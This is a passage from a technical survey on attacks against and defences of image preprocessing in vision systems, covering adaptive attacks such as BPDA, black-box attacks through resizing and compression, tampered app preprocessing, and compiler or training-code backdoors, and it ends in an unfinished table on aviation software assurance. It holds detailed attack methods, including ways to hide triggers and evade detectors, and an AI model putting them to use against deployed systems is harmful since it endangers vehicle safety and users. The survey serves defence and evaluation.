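Jiang and colleagues consider electromagnetic shielding the most effective defence and also recommend better handling of lost lines. If the receiver left a gap for each missing line, the lines below would stay in position and keep their colours. The receiver already detects the error, so it could also flag the frame as unreliable to the rest of the system.

*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer attack that neither measure would necessarily stop. The attack interferes with the sensor's analogue signal before it is digitised. The sensor then calculates its error-detection codes from the altered readings, so the digital checks detect no error.

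Other researchers have begun to focus on defence. *Anti-ESIA* (2024) looks for ways to reduce the effects of electromagnetic attacks on camera images. A review for the USENIX Security conference, *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (2026), argues that the field should spend less effort on finding further vulnerable devices and more on theory and prevention.

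### Exposure and white balance

Automatic exposure interfered with GlitchHiker's more precise attacks, but it can also help an attacker. If a camera adjusts its exposure to keep the average raw reading at 100, and an attacker's light raises the average to 200, the camera halves the exposure. A pedestrian's reading then drops from 60 to 30. The real scene becomes harder to see, while the attacker's light is still bright.

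*GhostImage* (2020) describes an attack that uses this effect. A projector shines a pattern into the camera, and lens flare (reflections inside the lens) carries the pattern to another part of the picture. The attack calculation accounts for both the flare and the exposure adjustment. Success rates reached 100 percent in some tests but depended on the distance between the projector and the camera. The attack requires only light and a clear line of sight, unlike an attack on raw data.

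Grey-world white balance has a similar weakness in principle. Suppose every colour value in a scene is 100, and a red lamp raises the red values in a fifth of the picture to 150. The average red value rises to 110, so the ISP multiplies all red values by 0.91. The area outside the lamp's light then turns slightly blue-green. Most classifiers would probably tolerate this tint, but a stronger light could shift the colours further.

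### Raw data as a defence

If an ISP can destroy an attacker's pattern, a designer might use one to clean suspicious images. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, tested this idea against ordinary adversarial examples. Their defence takes a finished colour image and works backwards:

1. A neural network estimates the raw data that a camera would have recorded.
2. A second network turns this estimate back into a colour image.
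3. A conventional software ISP does the same.
4. The defence blends the two images, with a weight of 0.7 for the network's version and 0.3 for the ISP's, and passes the result to the classifier.

The networks were trained on 20,000 pairs of raw and colour images, none of them adversarial. Real raw data contains traces of the lens, the colour filters and the sensor's noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first network therefore reconstructs what a real sensor would plausibly have recorded and leaves out the attacker's pattern. When they trained the networks on artificial raw data instead, accuracy under PGD, a standard attack, fell from 66.2 to 47.3 percent.

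The table compares the defence with the best of six other defences that process the image before classification. It gives the share of attacked ImageNet images that a standard classifier, ResNet-101, still labelled correctly. Where Zhang and colleagues tested two strengths of attack, the table gives results for the stronger one.

| Attack | Best of six other defences | Raw-data defence |
|---|---|---|
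| FGSM (one large step) | 43.9% | 58.9% |
| PGD (many small steps) | 50.1% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change) | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| BPDA (designed to defeat this kind of defence) | 6.4% | 38.9% |

Only the last row, BPDA, involves an adaptive attacker. For the other attacks, Zhang and colleagues calculated the pixel changes using the classifier alone. BPDA runs the image through the defence as usual, but when calculating which pixels to change, it replaces the parts that block the calculation with simple approximations. The raw-data defence did much better than its rivals against BPDA, but the classifier still misclassified most of the images. Zhang and colleagues had to modify the defence slightly for this test.

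Zhang and colleagues included the conventional ISP partly because an attacker cannot calculate its effect directly. This obstacle is weaker than it appears, because *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, which Heide also worked on, showed that a trained stand-in was enough to defeat two closed commercial chips. An attacker could train a similar stand-in for the defence's software ISP and combine it with the two networks, if their details are known. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing this attack, so the 38.9 percent accuracy under BPDA may overstate how well the defence would perform against a determined attacker.

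## Attacks on the preprocessing and the network together

The raw-data defence is one of many attempts to protect against adversarial examples with preprocessing. The idea is attractive because a change designed for the network alone may not survive preprocessing.

A system that reduces each pixel to 4 bits has 16 possible values, 17 levels apart (0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255). A pixel of 100 becomes 102, the nearest of these values. If an attacker raises the pixel to 108, it still becomes 102, and the change disappears. But raising a pixel of 104 by the same 8 levels gives 112, which becomes 119 instead of 102, so the network receives a change of 17 levels.

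JPEG compression has a similar effect on patterns. It represents each small block of the image as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, with the coarsest rounding for the finest waves. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, JPEG compression reduced the attacks' success rates against one group of detectors from 86.5–97.6 percent to 45.2–67.2 percent. *How stealthy is stealthy?* reports a much greater loss for one version of Square Attack, a black-box method, with only about 15 percent of its images keeping their full effect after compression.

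### Compression and random resizing as defences

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested whether compression could reverse an attack. Most classifiers are trained on JPEG images, and an adversarial change probably produces an image unlike any of them. Compressing the image again might make it resemble the training images.

Dziugaite and colleagues used a one-step attack on OverFeat, an image classifier, with changes of 1, 5 or 10 levels per pixel. On unaltered images, OverFeat gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. The one-level attack reduced this to below 0.15, and JPEG compression raised it to just over 0.4. Compression barely helped against the larger changes, although even those were hard for people to see. They concluded that JPEG was "far from a solution".

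Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, were more optimistic. In one example, an attack made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit of 100, and compression restored the right answer. They also retrained the classifier on images at nine levels of compression and combined the resulting models, which corrected most of the errors. However, they calculated the attacks on the original classifier, without the compression step.

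Random resizing makes attacks harder because the preprocessing changes each time an image is processed. In 2018, Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that enlarges a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330 and places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8 percent accuracy, and they considered it computationally impossible to attack many more of the combinations.

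### Calculating through a defence

White-box attacks usually follow the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's error. Rounding makes the gradient useless. In the 4-bit example, raising a pixel from 104 to 105 leaves the output at 102, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction, even though an adversarial example may be only a few levels away.

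Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to attack such a system anyway. Their method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), is the one that Zhang and colleagues later used to test the raw-data defence. It works as follows:

1. Run the current image *x* through the real preprocessing *P* and the network *f*.
2. Calculate how the network's error depends on each value in *P*(*x*).
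3. Carry this result back to *x* through a smooth function that behaves roughly like *P*.
4. Move each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, stay within the limit *ε*, and repeat.

For rounding, the smooth function can return its input, because the rounded image looks much like the original. The attacker then assumes that raising a pixel by one level raises the output by one level. Suppose the pixel starts at 104, each step adds 2 levels, and the network makes a mistake when it receives 119. The pixel moves to 106, 108 and 110 while the output stays at 102. At 112 the output jumps to 119, and the attack succeeds within a limit of 8 levels because the assumed slope, though wrong at every step, had the right sign.

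The same stand-in works for JPEG compression. Some defences, such as thermometer encoding, need a closer one. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds its value exceeds. Athalye and colleagues replaced each step from zero to one with a gradual slope. Their attack reduced the accuracy of a network defended only by the encoding to zero, compared with 50 percent under the earlier attack.

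The attacker still has to run the real preprocessing on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both directions, their attacks became many times weaker or failed completely, because they optimised the image for a system that used the smooth function instead of the real preprocessing.

For random preprocessing, the attacker samples several versions at each step and averages their gradients, without needing to try every combination. Athalye and colleagues used this method against random resizing and reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero with changes of at most 8 levels, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. They also defeated five defences by Chuan Guo and colleagues, including JPEG compression, reduced bit depth and random cropping. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60 percent in its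 original tests, but the attack reduced accuracy to zero.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, not all of them based on preprocessing. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, which teaches the network itself to classify adversarial examples correctly.

### Newer compression methods

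Researchers have since replaced JPEG with neural networks that learn to compress images. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these networks as defences for ResNet-50, a standard classifier. The table gives the share of ImageNet images ResNet-50 classified correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Hyperprior is a learned compressor that aims to stay close to the original pixels, while CRDR can also fill in realistic detail.

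| Attack | JPEG | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| On the network alone | 60.8% | 27.2% | 57.4% |
| Through the compressor's own gradients | 5.2% | 78.7% | 23.9% |
| Through a network trained to imitate the compressor | 0.2% | 0.02% | 26.6% |

JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so the third row uses a smoothed version. JPEG looks like a good defence in the second row but a worthless one in the last.

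Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers and got nearly the same accuracy, so the gradients had contained almost no useful information. An evaluator who ran only the usual white-box attack, shown in the third row, would miss this and conclude that the defence was almost perfect.

CRDR kept some accuracy under every attack in the table. Räber and colleagues attribute this to realism, because the compressor replaces the attacker's pattern with plausible detail of its own, such as the texture of leaves. But these attacks took only ten steps per image, and in a smaller test with 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy fell to 6.5 percent. With a limit of 4 levels instead of 8, the realistic version kept 19.2 percent and a less realistic one 7.7 percent. Realism seems to make the attack harder, but it is weak protection for a system that already misclassifies 38 percent of unaltered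 images. Adding CRDR also reduced the accuracy of all 11 already robust classifiers that Räber and colleagues tried.

Researchers still publish tests in which the attacker ignores the defence. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) compares six preprocessing defences using only a one-step attack on the network alone. *MissClick* (2026), which attacks models that decide where to click on a screen, reports that JPEG compression and slight blurring reduced the attack's success rate on one model from 75 percent to below 21 percent. The paper cautions that this result does not show how well an attack designed around the preprocessing would work.

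### When the attacker sees only the label

A black-box attacker cannot calculate gradients and has to learn from the system's outputs. Sitawarin and colleagues found that ordinary preprocessing wastes many of the attacker's queries and developed two ways to avoid this.

The first works for cropping and resizing. The attacker shrinks the image to the network's input size and runs a standard attack on the small version. The system's own resizer leaves an image of that size alone, so every query reaches the network unchanged. The attacker then looks for the large image closest to the original that shrinks to the finished adversarial example. For a linear resizer with weights *M*, there is an exact formula:

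*x*′ = *x* + *M*⁺(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *z* is the resized original image, *z*′ is its adversarial version, and *M*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *M*, which gives the smallest change that produces a given output.

Attackers need the second method for rounding and JPEG compression, because the output of these steps can take only certain values. The attacker applies the preprocessing to each trial image before submitting it, so that the search favours changes that survive the preprocessing. The attacker then uses a smooth version of the preprocessing to propagate the estimated gradient back to the original image.

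The table shows the average change needed to fool a ResNet-18 classifier with HopSkipJump, one of the adapted attacks. Smaller numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing from 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
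| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned compression (Hyperprior) | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Attacks that ignore the crop do worse by about as much as expected, given that some of their changes fall on border pixels that the crop discards. In the tests that tracked progress over time, the attacks stopped improving after about 10,000 queries, and those that ignored the preprocessing never caught up with those that accounted for it.

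The informed attacker needed less than half as much change with JPEG compression as without preprocessing. One likely reason is that rounding enlarges a small change that crosses a threshold, as in the 4-bit example. Compression can also help an attacker who alters the image afterwards. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) found that altering JPEG-compressed images reduced accuracy more than an ordinary attack with a similar PSNR.

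The gains were less complete for learned compression and for several steps in a row. When the system resized an image, cropped it and then applied JPEG compression, accounting for all three steps reduced the average change a targeted attack had to make to the image from 283 to 154, compared with 19 without preprocessing. A realistic chain of steps can therefore still hinder a black-box attacker who knows exactly what it contains.

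### Recovering unknown preprocessing

An attacker can use the same labels to find out what the preprocessing is. Sitawarin and colleagues first search for two images that differ by one level in a single pixel but receive different labels from the system, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change to the images is therefore likely to alter at least one of the labels.

The attacker then guesses the preprocessing, for example bilinear resizing to 224×224, and alters both images in ways that this resizing would erase. If the guess is right, the network receives the same arrays as before and both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, some of the alteration reaches the network and a label will probably change. Repeating the test with different alterations makes it unlikely that a wrong guess will pass.

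Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on publicly hosted ImageNet classifiers, sampling ten for each experiment. Identifying one of the common resizing settings took about 49 queries on average. When the output size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, finding it took 632 queries, though the number varied widely. Identifying the cropping took 52 queries, and identifying the JPEG quality took 70. Xiao and colleagues had probed cloud services with hidden images of animals, which requires a resizer that is vulnerable to scaling attacks. This method does not need such a resizer, because it relies only on differences that the preprocessing erases, and every downscaler erases some.

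### Images that become adversarial after preprocessing

Preprocessing can also hide an attack from a detector that inspects the uploaded file. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, describe images that a classifier usually labels correctly at full size but misclassifies after scaling or JPEG compression. The images look the same to a person before and after preprocessing, whereas a scaling attack reveals a different picture.

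The attack combines a broad pattern that misleads the network with a fine pattern that cancels the broad pattern's effect until preprocessing removes the fine detail. For example, the broad pattern might raise four neighbouring pixels by 4 levels each, while the fine pattern changes them by 6, −6, 6 and −6. The pixels in the full-size image then change by 10, −2, 10 and −2. Averaging them in pairs leaves changes of 4 and 4, which is the broad pattern alone.

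The attacker does not know the target network or its exact preprocessing, so Zou and colleagues calculate both patterns on a different network, the source model, in two stages:

1. They train a neural network to generate the broad pattern. During training, they vary the image size and JPEG quality at random, and they add extra fine detail so that the pattern learns to work even if some of that detail survives. This takes about 15 hours.
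2. For each image, they adjust the fine pattern over 100 steps. The source model's internal response to the full-size image should match its response to the original photograph, while its response to the processed image should match the one that the broad pattern alone would cause. This takes 1.6 seconds per image.

The combined change is at most 16 levels per pixel. Zou and colleagues tested the attack with four source models and 22 target models, using one ImageNet photograph from each class. After preprocessing, it fooled the robust target models in 96.3 percent of cases on average. Only four of these eight models had undergone adversarial training, so the figure is weaker evidence about modern robust networks than it seems. The 16-level limit is also twice the limit in the compression tests by Räber and colleagues.

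The disguise was less reliable than the attack. Before preprocessing, adversarially trained models labeled about 84 percent of the images correctly, but normally trained models labeled only about 63 percent correctly. A separate detector of adversarial examples failed to flag 89.2 percent of the images, roughly four times the rate for ordinary attacks. The images also showed none of the usual signs of a scaling attack in Decamouflage's minimum-filter and spectrum checks.

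The broad pattern survives area scaling, as does the hidden text in Zhao and colleagues' pictures. The attack's success rate stayed high with every scaling method and JPEG version that Zou and colleagues tried. In tests with 100 images per attack, it also outperformed six other attacks on image-recognition services from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. If a system neither scales nor compresses the image, the fine pattern remains and the attack usually fails. The attacker can then send an already processed copy, but that copy lacks the disguise.

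A detector that inspects the array just before it enters the network should remove most of the attacker's advantage, because the fine pattern is gone by then. The detector would still have to recognise an ordinary adversarial example. Zou and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### Testing the deployed system

A robustness test that feeds ready-made arrays straight to the network can make a deployed system look either safer or more vulnerable than it is. Sitawarin and colleagues found that JPEG compression made the system easier to fool than the network alone, while a chain of three preprocessing steps made it harder. They therefore recommend evaluating the entire pipeline.

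Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested how preprocessing affects attacks on face recognition systems. These systems first find a face, crop the picture around it and resize the crop. Croft and colleagues kept the recognition network the same and varied the preprocessing, using seven face detectors and four resizing methods. They ran three attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 people to try to stop the system from matching photographs of the same person.

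The attacks almost always worked when the attacker and the system used the same face detector. When the detectors differed, the success rate fell to as low as 22 percent, because a change designed for one crop lost much of its effect in another. The resizing method made little difference. The attacker can compensate by averaging over several crops and resizing methods at each step, as with random resizing. In one case, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent.

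Even this experiment left out part of the pipeline. Croft and colleagues used photographs of faces that were already aligned, and in the main tests they kept the crop from the unaltered photograph. A real system would detect the face again in the altered photograph. When they tested this with one detector, the attacker's changes shifted the crop slightly, which made two of the three attacks noticeably weaker.

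A test of *f*(*P*(*x*)) should therefore begin with files or scenes that an attacker could supply. It should run every preprocessing step with the deployed software and settings, and measure how large the attacker's change is in the original image, since a small change there may be a large one after preprocessing. The test also needs an adaptive attacker who knows *P*, and more than one way of calculating through *P*. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if it withstands every attack. They list signs that a test has missed something, such as a black-box attack beating a white-box one, or an attack sometimes failing even with no limit on the change. Hyperprior shows the first of these signs in the table above.

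The most complete tests use the finished product. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test in which production cars from two leading brands drove past adversarial signs. The signs made the cars display a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. Each car passed each sign ten times, and the researchers cleared its memory of earlier signs between runs. The overall success rate was 97 percent.

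These drives tested the camera, ISP, resizer and network together, along with any checks the manufacturers had added. But they took place on one sunny afternoon, and nobody can tell from a result on the dashboard which component was at fault. If a manufacturer later changed the resizer in a software update, the result might no longer apply. Replaying recorded raw frames through the old and new software would be a cheaper way to check than repeating the drives, as long as the replay includes attacks redesigned for the new resizer.

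## Tampering with preprocessing code and settings

An attacker with access to the software can deliberately change the preprocessing, which a software update can also do by accident. The change replaces *P* with *P′*, so the system outputs *f*(*P′*(*x*)) instead of *f*(*P*(*x*)). The attacker might gain access through a stolen password, a malicious contribution to an open-source library or a memory fault in a decoder.

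Several parts of a system determine *P*. Shared libraries decode and resize the image, and a configuration file may set the input size, colour order and normalisation constants. Calibration data describes the individual camera. PilotNet, for example, uses the camera's stored position to correct its view of the road. Other steps run as compiled code in the application or the ISP.

Developers can detect tampering with a network's weights by recording a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights file. The resizer is usually not in that file, so an attacker can replace it and change the arrays the network receives without changing the checksum.

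Some developers put preprocessing into the network file. *MLModelScope* (Dakkak, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an object detector whose file includes resizing and normalisation. A checksum of that file covers both steps, but not the decoder or the ISP.

### What accidental mismatches cost

Developers often train a network with one set of libraries and deploy it with another. The resulting loss of accuracy gives an idea of how much harm a small deliberate change could do.

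In *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019) changed one preprocessing step at a time before giving images to the classifier Inception-v3. Its predictions changed when they swapped the colour order, left out a crop, used another resizing method or normalised the pixels in a different order. These were single examples, so they do not show how often such errors occur. The same team (Dakkak and colleagues) later measured the accuracy of six models on ImageNet's whole validation set. The table gives the results for four of them.

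| Model | Correct preprocessing | Red and blue swapped | Crop left out | Different normalisation order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78.41% | 67.44% | 78.27% | 78.41% |
| MobileNet 1.0 | 73.27% | 59.22% | 71.26% | 73.27% |
| ResNet50-V1 | 77.38% | 63.21% | 75.87% | 77.40% |
| VGG19 | 74.15% | 60.41% | 72.66% | 74.14% |

Swapping red and blue turns a stop sign from red (200, 30, 40) to blue (40, 30, 200). It doesn't change grey or white areas, and many objects are recognisable by shape, which is probably why most predictions stay the same. Changing the normalisation order made almost no difference on average, although it had changed the prediction for the example image.

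Using the wrong normalisation range does far more damage. Suppose a network expects values from −1 to 1, so the software subtracts 127.5 from each pixel and divides the result by 127.5. An attacker edits the configuration file so that the software subtracts 0 and divides by 255, which gives values from 0 to 1.

| Stored pixel | Value the network expects | Value it receives | Pixel that would normally give this value |
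|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 127.5 |
| 50 | −0.61 | 0.20 | 152.5 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 227.5 |
| 255 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 255 |

The network now processes a pixel of value *x* as if its value were 127.5 + *x*/2, so black becomes mid-grey and contrast falls by half.

In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) measured how this mistake and three others affected classifiers running on Android phones. The wrong range lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and swapping the colours lowered it by 7 to 19. Rotating the image by 90 degrees reduced it by 21 to 39 points, and using a different resizer by 1 to 3. Object detectors lost at most about 4 points on their usual accuracy measure from the wrong range or colour order.

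None of these mistakes produces an error message, because the array still has the right size and type. Silent failures are common. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found that 36.2 percent of faults appeared only when the app ran its network. In 35.5 percent of those cases, the app gave unexpected results without reporting an error.

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compares two ways of fitting ultrasound images to a network's input size. With the same images and networks, adding blank borders to preserve the image's proportions gave an average error of 16.59 mm, while squeezing the image to fit gave 49.45 mm. Squeezing made every measurement too small because it compressed the head along one axis.

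### Other resizers and decoders

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, tested how much the choice of resizer matters. They trained the classifier ResNet-50 on images resized with Pillow's bilinear method, then tested it with six resizers. They trained a second version by picking one of the six resizers at random each time.

| Resizer used in the test | Trained with Pillow bilinear only | Trained with all six |
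|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57% | 76.15% |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.51% | 76.34% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.35% | 76.44% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 74.07% | 76.33% |
| Pillow nearest neighbour | 72.17% | 75.88% |
| OpenCV nearest neighbour | 72.09% | 75.79% |

Mixed training nearly removed the differences with almost no loss of accuracy. A larger follow-up benchmark, *SysNoise* (2023), found that small networks suffer most from a change of resizer. With the worst resizer, a tiny classifier for microcontrollers lost 9.31 points, while the much larger EfficientNet-B4 lost only 0.93. The findings on adversarial training conflict. Wang and colleagues found that it made accuracy more consistent across resizers but greatly lowered overall accuracy, while *SysNoise* found that it could worsen the losses from a new resizer or decoder.

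Decoders differ less than resizers. A JPEG file stores brightness and colour separately, and the decoder converts them to red, green and blue. Li and colleagues found that Pillow multiplies one of the stored colour values by 1.402 to get red, while OpenCV uses 1.403. If the brightness is 100 and the colour value is 46 above its midpoint, Pillow gets 164.492, which rounds to 164, and OpenCV gets 164.538, which rounds to 165. Some decoders also use a faster, less exact method to rebuild the image from its stored wave patterns.

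Such differences can still change predictions. In *SysNoise*, classifiers trained with NVIDIA's DALI decoder lost between 0.1 and 2 points of accuracy on average when other software decoded the images. Object detectors and models that label every pixel were almost unaffected. Pillow's and OpenCV's decoders gave nearly identical accuracy in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

### An attack on deployed apps

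Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Model*, tampered with preprocessing in real Android apps. They collected 517 apps that run a TensorFlow Lite model on the phone, 320 of which use ML Kit, Google's toolkit for tasks such as face detection. The attack works as follows:

1. Unpack the app and find the code that prepares an image for ML Kit. Developers often scramble the names in their code to hinder this, so the search relies on fixed numbers and Android functions that scrambling leaves unchanged.
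2. Overwrite the image's width, height or rotation, for example by always setting the rotation to 180 degrees.
3. Repackage the app and offer it in an unofficial app store.

The attacker does not need to understand the network or alter its file. Sang and colleagues inserted their code into 261 of the 320 apps, or 81.56 percent. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on such apps, describes all 261 as compromised, but the figure counts every app that accepted the code, whether or not it then gave wrong results. The original study shows the effect of a changed rotation in only two apps, where face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working. In a separate test with Google's sample code, larger width and height values slowed face detection.

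This attack damages every image, so a user would soon notice that face detection had stopped working. A subtler change could go unnoticed for longer. In the table of resizers, replacing Pillow's bilinear method with OpenCV's lowers accuracy by 1.2 points. On a fresh sample of 1,000 images, that is about 12 extra errors. The number of errors typically varies by 13 or 14 between samples, so the drop could easily look like chance.

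Replacing Pillow's bilinear method with OpenCV's also removes the protection that Pillow's wider kernel gives against scaling attacks, so an attacker could accept the slight loss of accuracy and submit attack images later. With mixed training, there would not even be a drop in accuracy to warn of the change, because the second version of ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate with OpenCV's method than with Pillow's.

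### Changes that wait for a trigger

A backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary images unchanged. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) hid one in the code that calculates the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. During training, the altered code copies some images, adds a small mark to the copies and labels them "hen". It then combines the loss on these copies with the ordinary loss, so the network learns both to classify ordinary images and to label marked ones "hen". The attacker does not need access to the training data or the finished network.

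Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the code while further training a network that already classified ImageNet photographs. The network's accuracy was 69.1 percent both before and after. When an image contained a nine-pixel mark, the network classified it as a hen 99 percent of the time. A one-pixel mark worked equally well and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. They also examined the automatic tests in three popular collections of training code. The tests checked that the loss had the right number of values, but not that the values were correct.

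Attackers can also exploit preprocessing code during training. Developers routinely flip, rotate or recolour training images at random to make a network more reliable. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes how an attacker can insert a backdoor through the random settings that control these changes, without directly changing the stored images.

Both attacks change what the network learns and therefore its weights. A checksum would not help, because the developer would calculate it after training, when the backdoor is already there.

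*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) attacks the compiler, the program that translates a finished network into code for a particular processor, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The attack uses an altered version of TVM, a widely used compiler, to add a few operations that check the network's input for a trigger. The compiled program returns the attacker's answer if the trigger is present and the network's own answer otherwise.

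The image trigger is a patch of 10×10 pixels. In each of the three colours, every pixel must either equal a certain value or differ from it, according to a secret pattern. That makes 300 yes-or-no conditions and about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns, so neither ordinary testing nor a deliberate search is likely to find the right one. The attacker can meet the conditions by changing values by one level, which people cannot see. The backdoor worked every time and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

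Preprocessing makes this trigger harder to deliver because the exact values have to appear in the array that reaches the network. Clifford and colleagues note that an attacker who can predict the preprocessing can design an image that produces those values, as in a scaling attack. JPEG compression or random noise might disable their version of the trigger, though a more robust one could survive.

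The attack in Blind Backdoors alters training code and the one in ImpNet alters the compiled network, so neither targets a deployed resizer. The attack on Android apps changes deployed preprocessing but has no trigger. Adding a trigger to this kind of attack looks straightforward. An altered resizer could process every image normally unless it found a secret pattern, in which case it would output a stored picture of a different road sign. The network's weights and its results on ordinary accuracy tests would stay the same.

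### Signatures and inventories

A digital signature lets a device check that a file came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. Secure boot applies this check at start-up, when each program verifies the next before running it. This can stop an attacker from replacing the resizer on a device if the signatures cover all the preprocessing software. Configuration files and calibration data need signatures too. Calibration differs from camera to camera, so a manufacturer would have to sign the data separately for each one, and a workshop that replaced a camera would need a way to get new data signed.

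A valid signature does not show that software is free of malicious code. If an attacker alters the compiler or a library before the manufacturer signs the result, the signature will still be valid. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that users have to trust the signer's whole supply chain. Secure boot also does not detect changes to a program in memory after it has started.

A software inventory lists the libraries in a product and their versions, so if someone discovers a fault in one version of Pillow, the operator can quickly find the affected systems. But a tampered library can have the expected name and version number, so the inventory should also include a checksum for each file. It should record the settings as well, since the same version of OpenCV offers both nearest-neighbour and area scaling. MLModelScope uses a text file that could serve as an example. For Inception-v3, it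 lists the colour order, the central crop of 87.5 percent, bilinear resizing to 299×299 and the two normalisation constants, both 127.5.

Such a file also makes it easy to check that training and deployment settings match. Another approach is to build the steps into the network. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which describes a plant disease classifier built this way, argues that this guarantees a single definition of preprocessing for training and deployment. However, the built-in steps it describes are random alterations that are switched off after training, so they do not by themselves ensure that the deployed decoder and resizer match those used in training. Checking that the settings match would also fail to detect an attacker who changed the shared definition before training.

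### Tests with known answers

A more direct test is to run reference images through the deployed preprocessing and compare the resulting arrays with stored ones, value by value. This can reveal changes too small to noticeably affect accuracy, such as a different resizer or a red value off by one.

Test images should be colourful and asymmetrical, because swapped colours don't show in a grey image and a rotation may not show in a symmetrical one. OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic methods give the same result at odd whole-number resizing ratios, so testers should include image sizes that give other ratios.

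Exact comparison also requires a fixed decoder, because the JPEG standard allows small differences between decoders' outputs. If the deployed hardware has its own decoder, testers can check its output within a small tolerance and check the later steps exactly, starting from an already decoded array.

Qiu and colleagues built a tool that automates much of this work. It records the output of each step on the phone, runs the same images through a reference version of the software and finds the first step where the results differ. To check for swapped colours, for instance, it swaps the red and blue values back and compares again. Recording added at most 3 milliseconds per image. They designed the tool to find accidental mistakes, and an attacker who controlled the app could falsify its records.

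Testing with reference images reveals a backdoor only if one of the images contains the trigger. An attacker who knows the images could program the altered software to return the correct arrays for them. Using fresh images for each test prevents this but does not make the trigger easier to find.

Running two independent resizers on every live image has a better chance of catching a backdoor. If only one of them contains the backdoor, their outputs will differ as soon as the attacker uses the trigger, so defenders don't need to know the trigger in advance. The system needs extra computing power and a safe response when the outputs differ.

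This comparison tolerates the normal differences between the two versions, so if they differ by up to two levels, an attacker can make changes of that size without raising an alarm. The comparison can also miss a backdoor in a decoding library if both programs use that library.

The comparison also cannot detect a backdoor that acts after preprocessing, such as ImpNet. To detect this kind, Clifford and colleagues suggest running the network twice, once on the normal array and once with a little random noise added. The noise should destroy the trigger, so completely different answers would suggest a backdoor. This doubles the network's computation, and a trigger designed to survive noise would defeat it.

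## What safety assurance checks in a conventional front end, and what it misses

Before a manufacturer can put a vision system in an aircraft, car or train, it has to provide assurance, which is the evidence and argument that the system is acceptably safe. Engineers are still working out what evidence a neural network needs, but they have decades of practice with resizers and decoders, so the front end can seem like the easy part.

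### How engineers assure ordinary software

Aviation has one of the strictest safety assurance processes. *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics* (Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2020) applies it to an aircraft that taxis by itself using two cameras. Analysts first classify each possible failure by severity. A failure that could cause a crash is catastrophic, and its probability must stay below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A failure that could seriously injure people is hazardous, and the limit is 10⁻⁷.

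An undetected error in the taxiing aircraft's position is hazardous because the aircraft could hit a vehicle or a person. Two of the components used to estimate the position rely on the cameras. One tracks the aircraft's movement with both cameras, and the other recognises objects in the left camera's images. Each must produce undetected errors at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, and no common failure may cause such errors in both. If their errors are independent, the chance that both produce an undetected error in the same hour is at most about 10⁻⁸.

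Analysts also give each piece of software an assurance level from A (most critical) to E. Both components in the example are at level B. The level determines how much evidence the developers must produce under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which has four steps. For a resizer, they might look like this:

| Step | Example |
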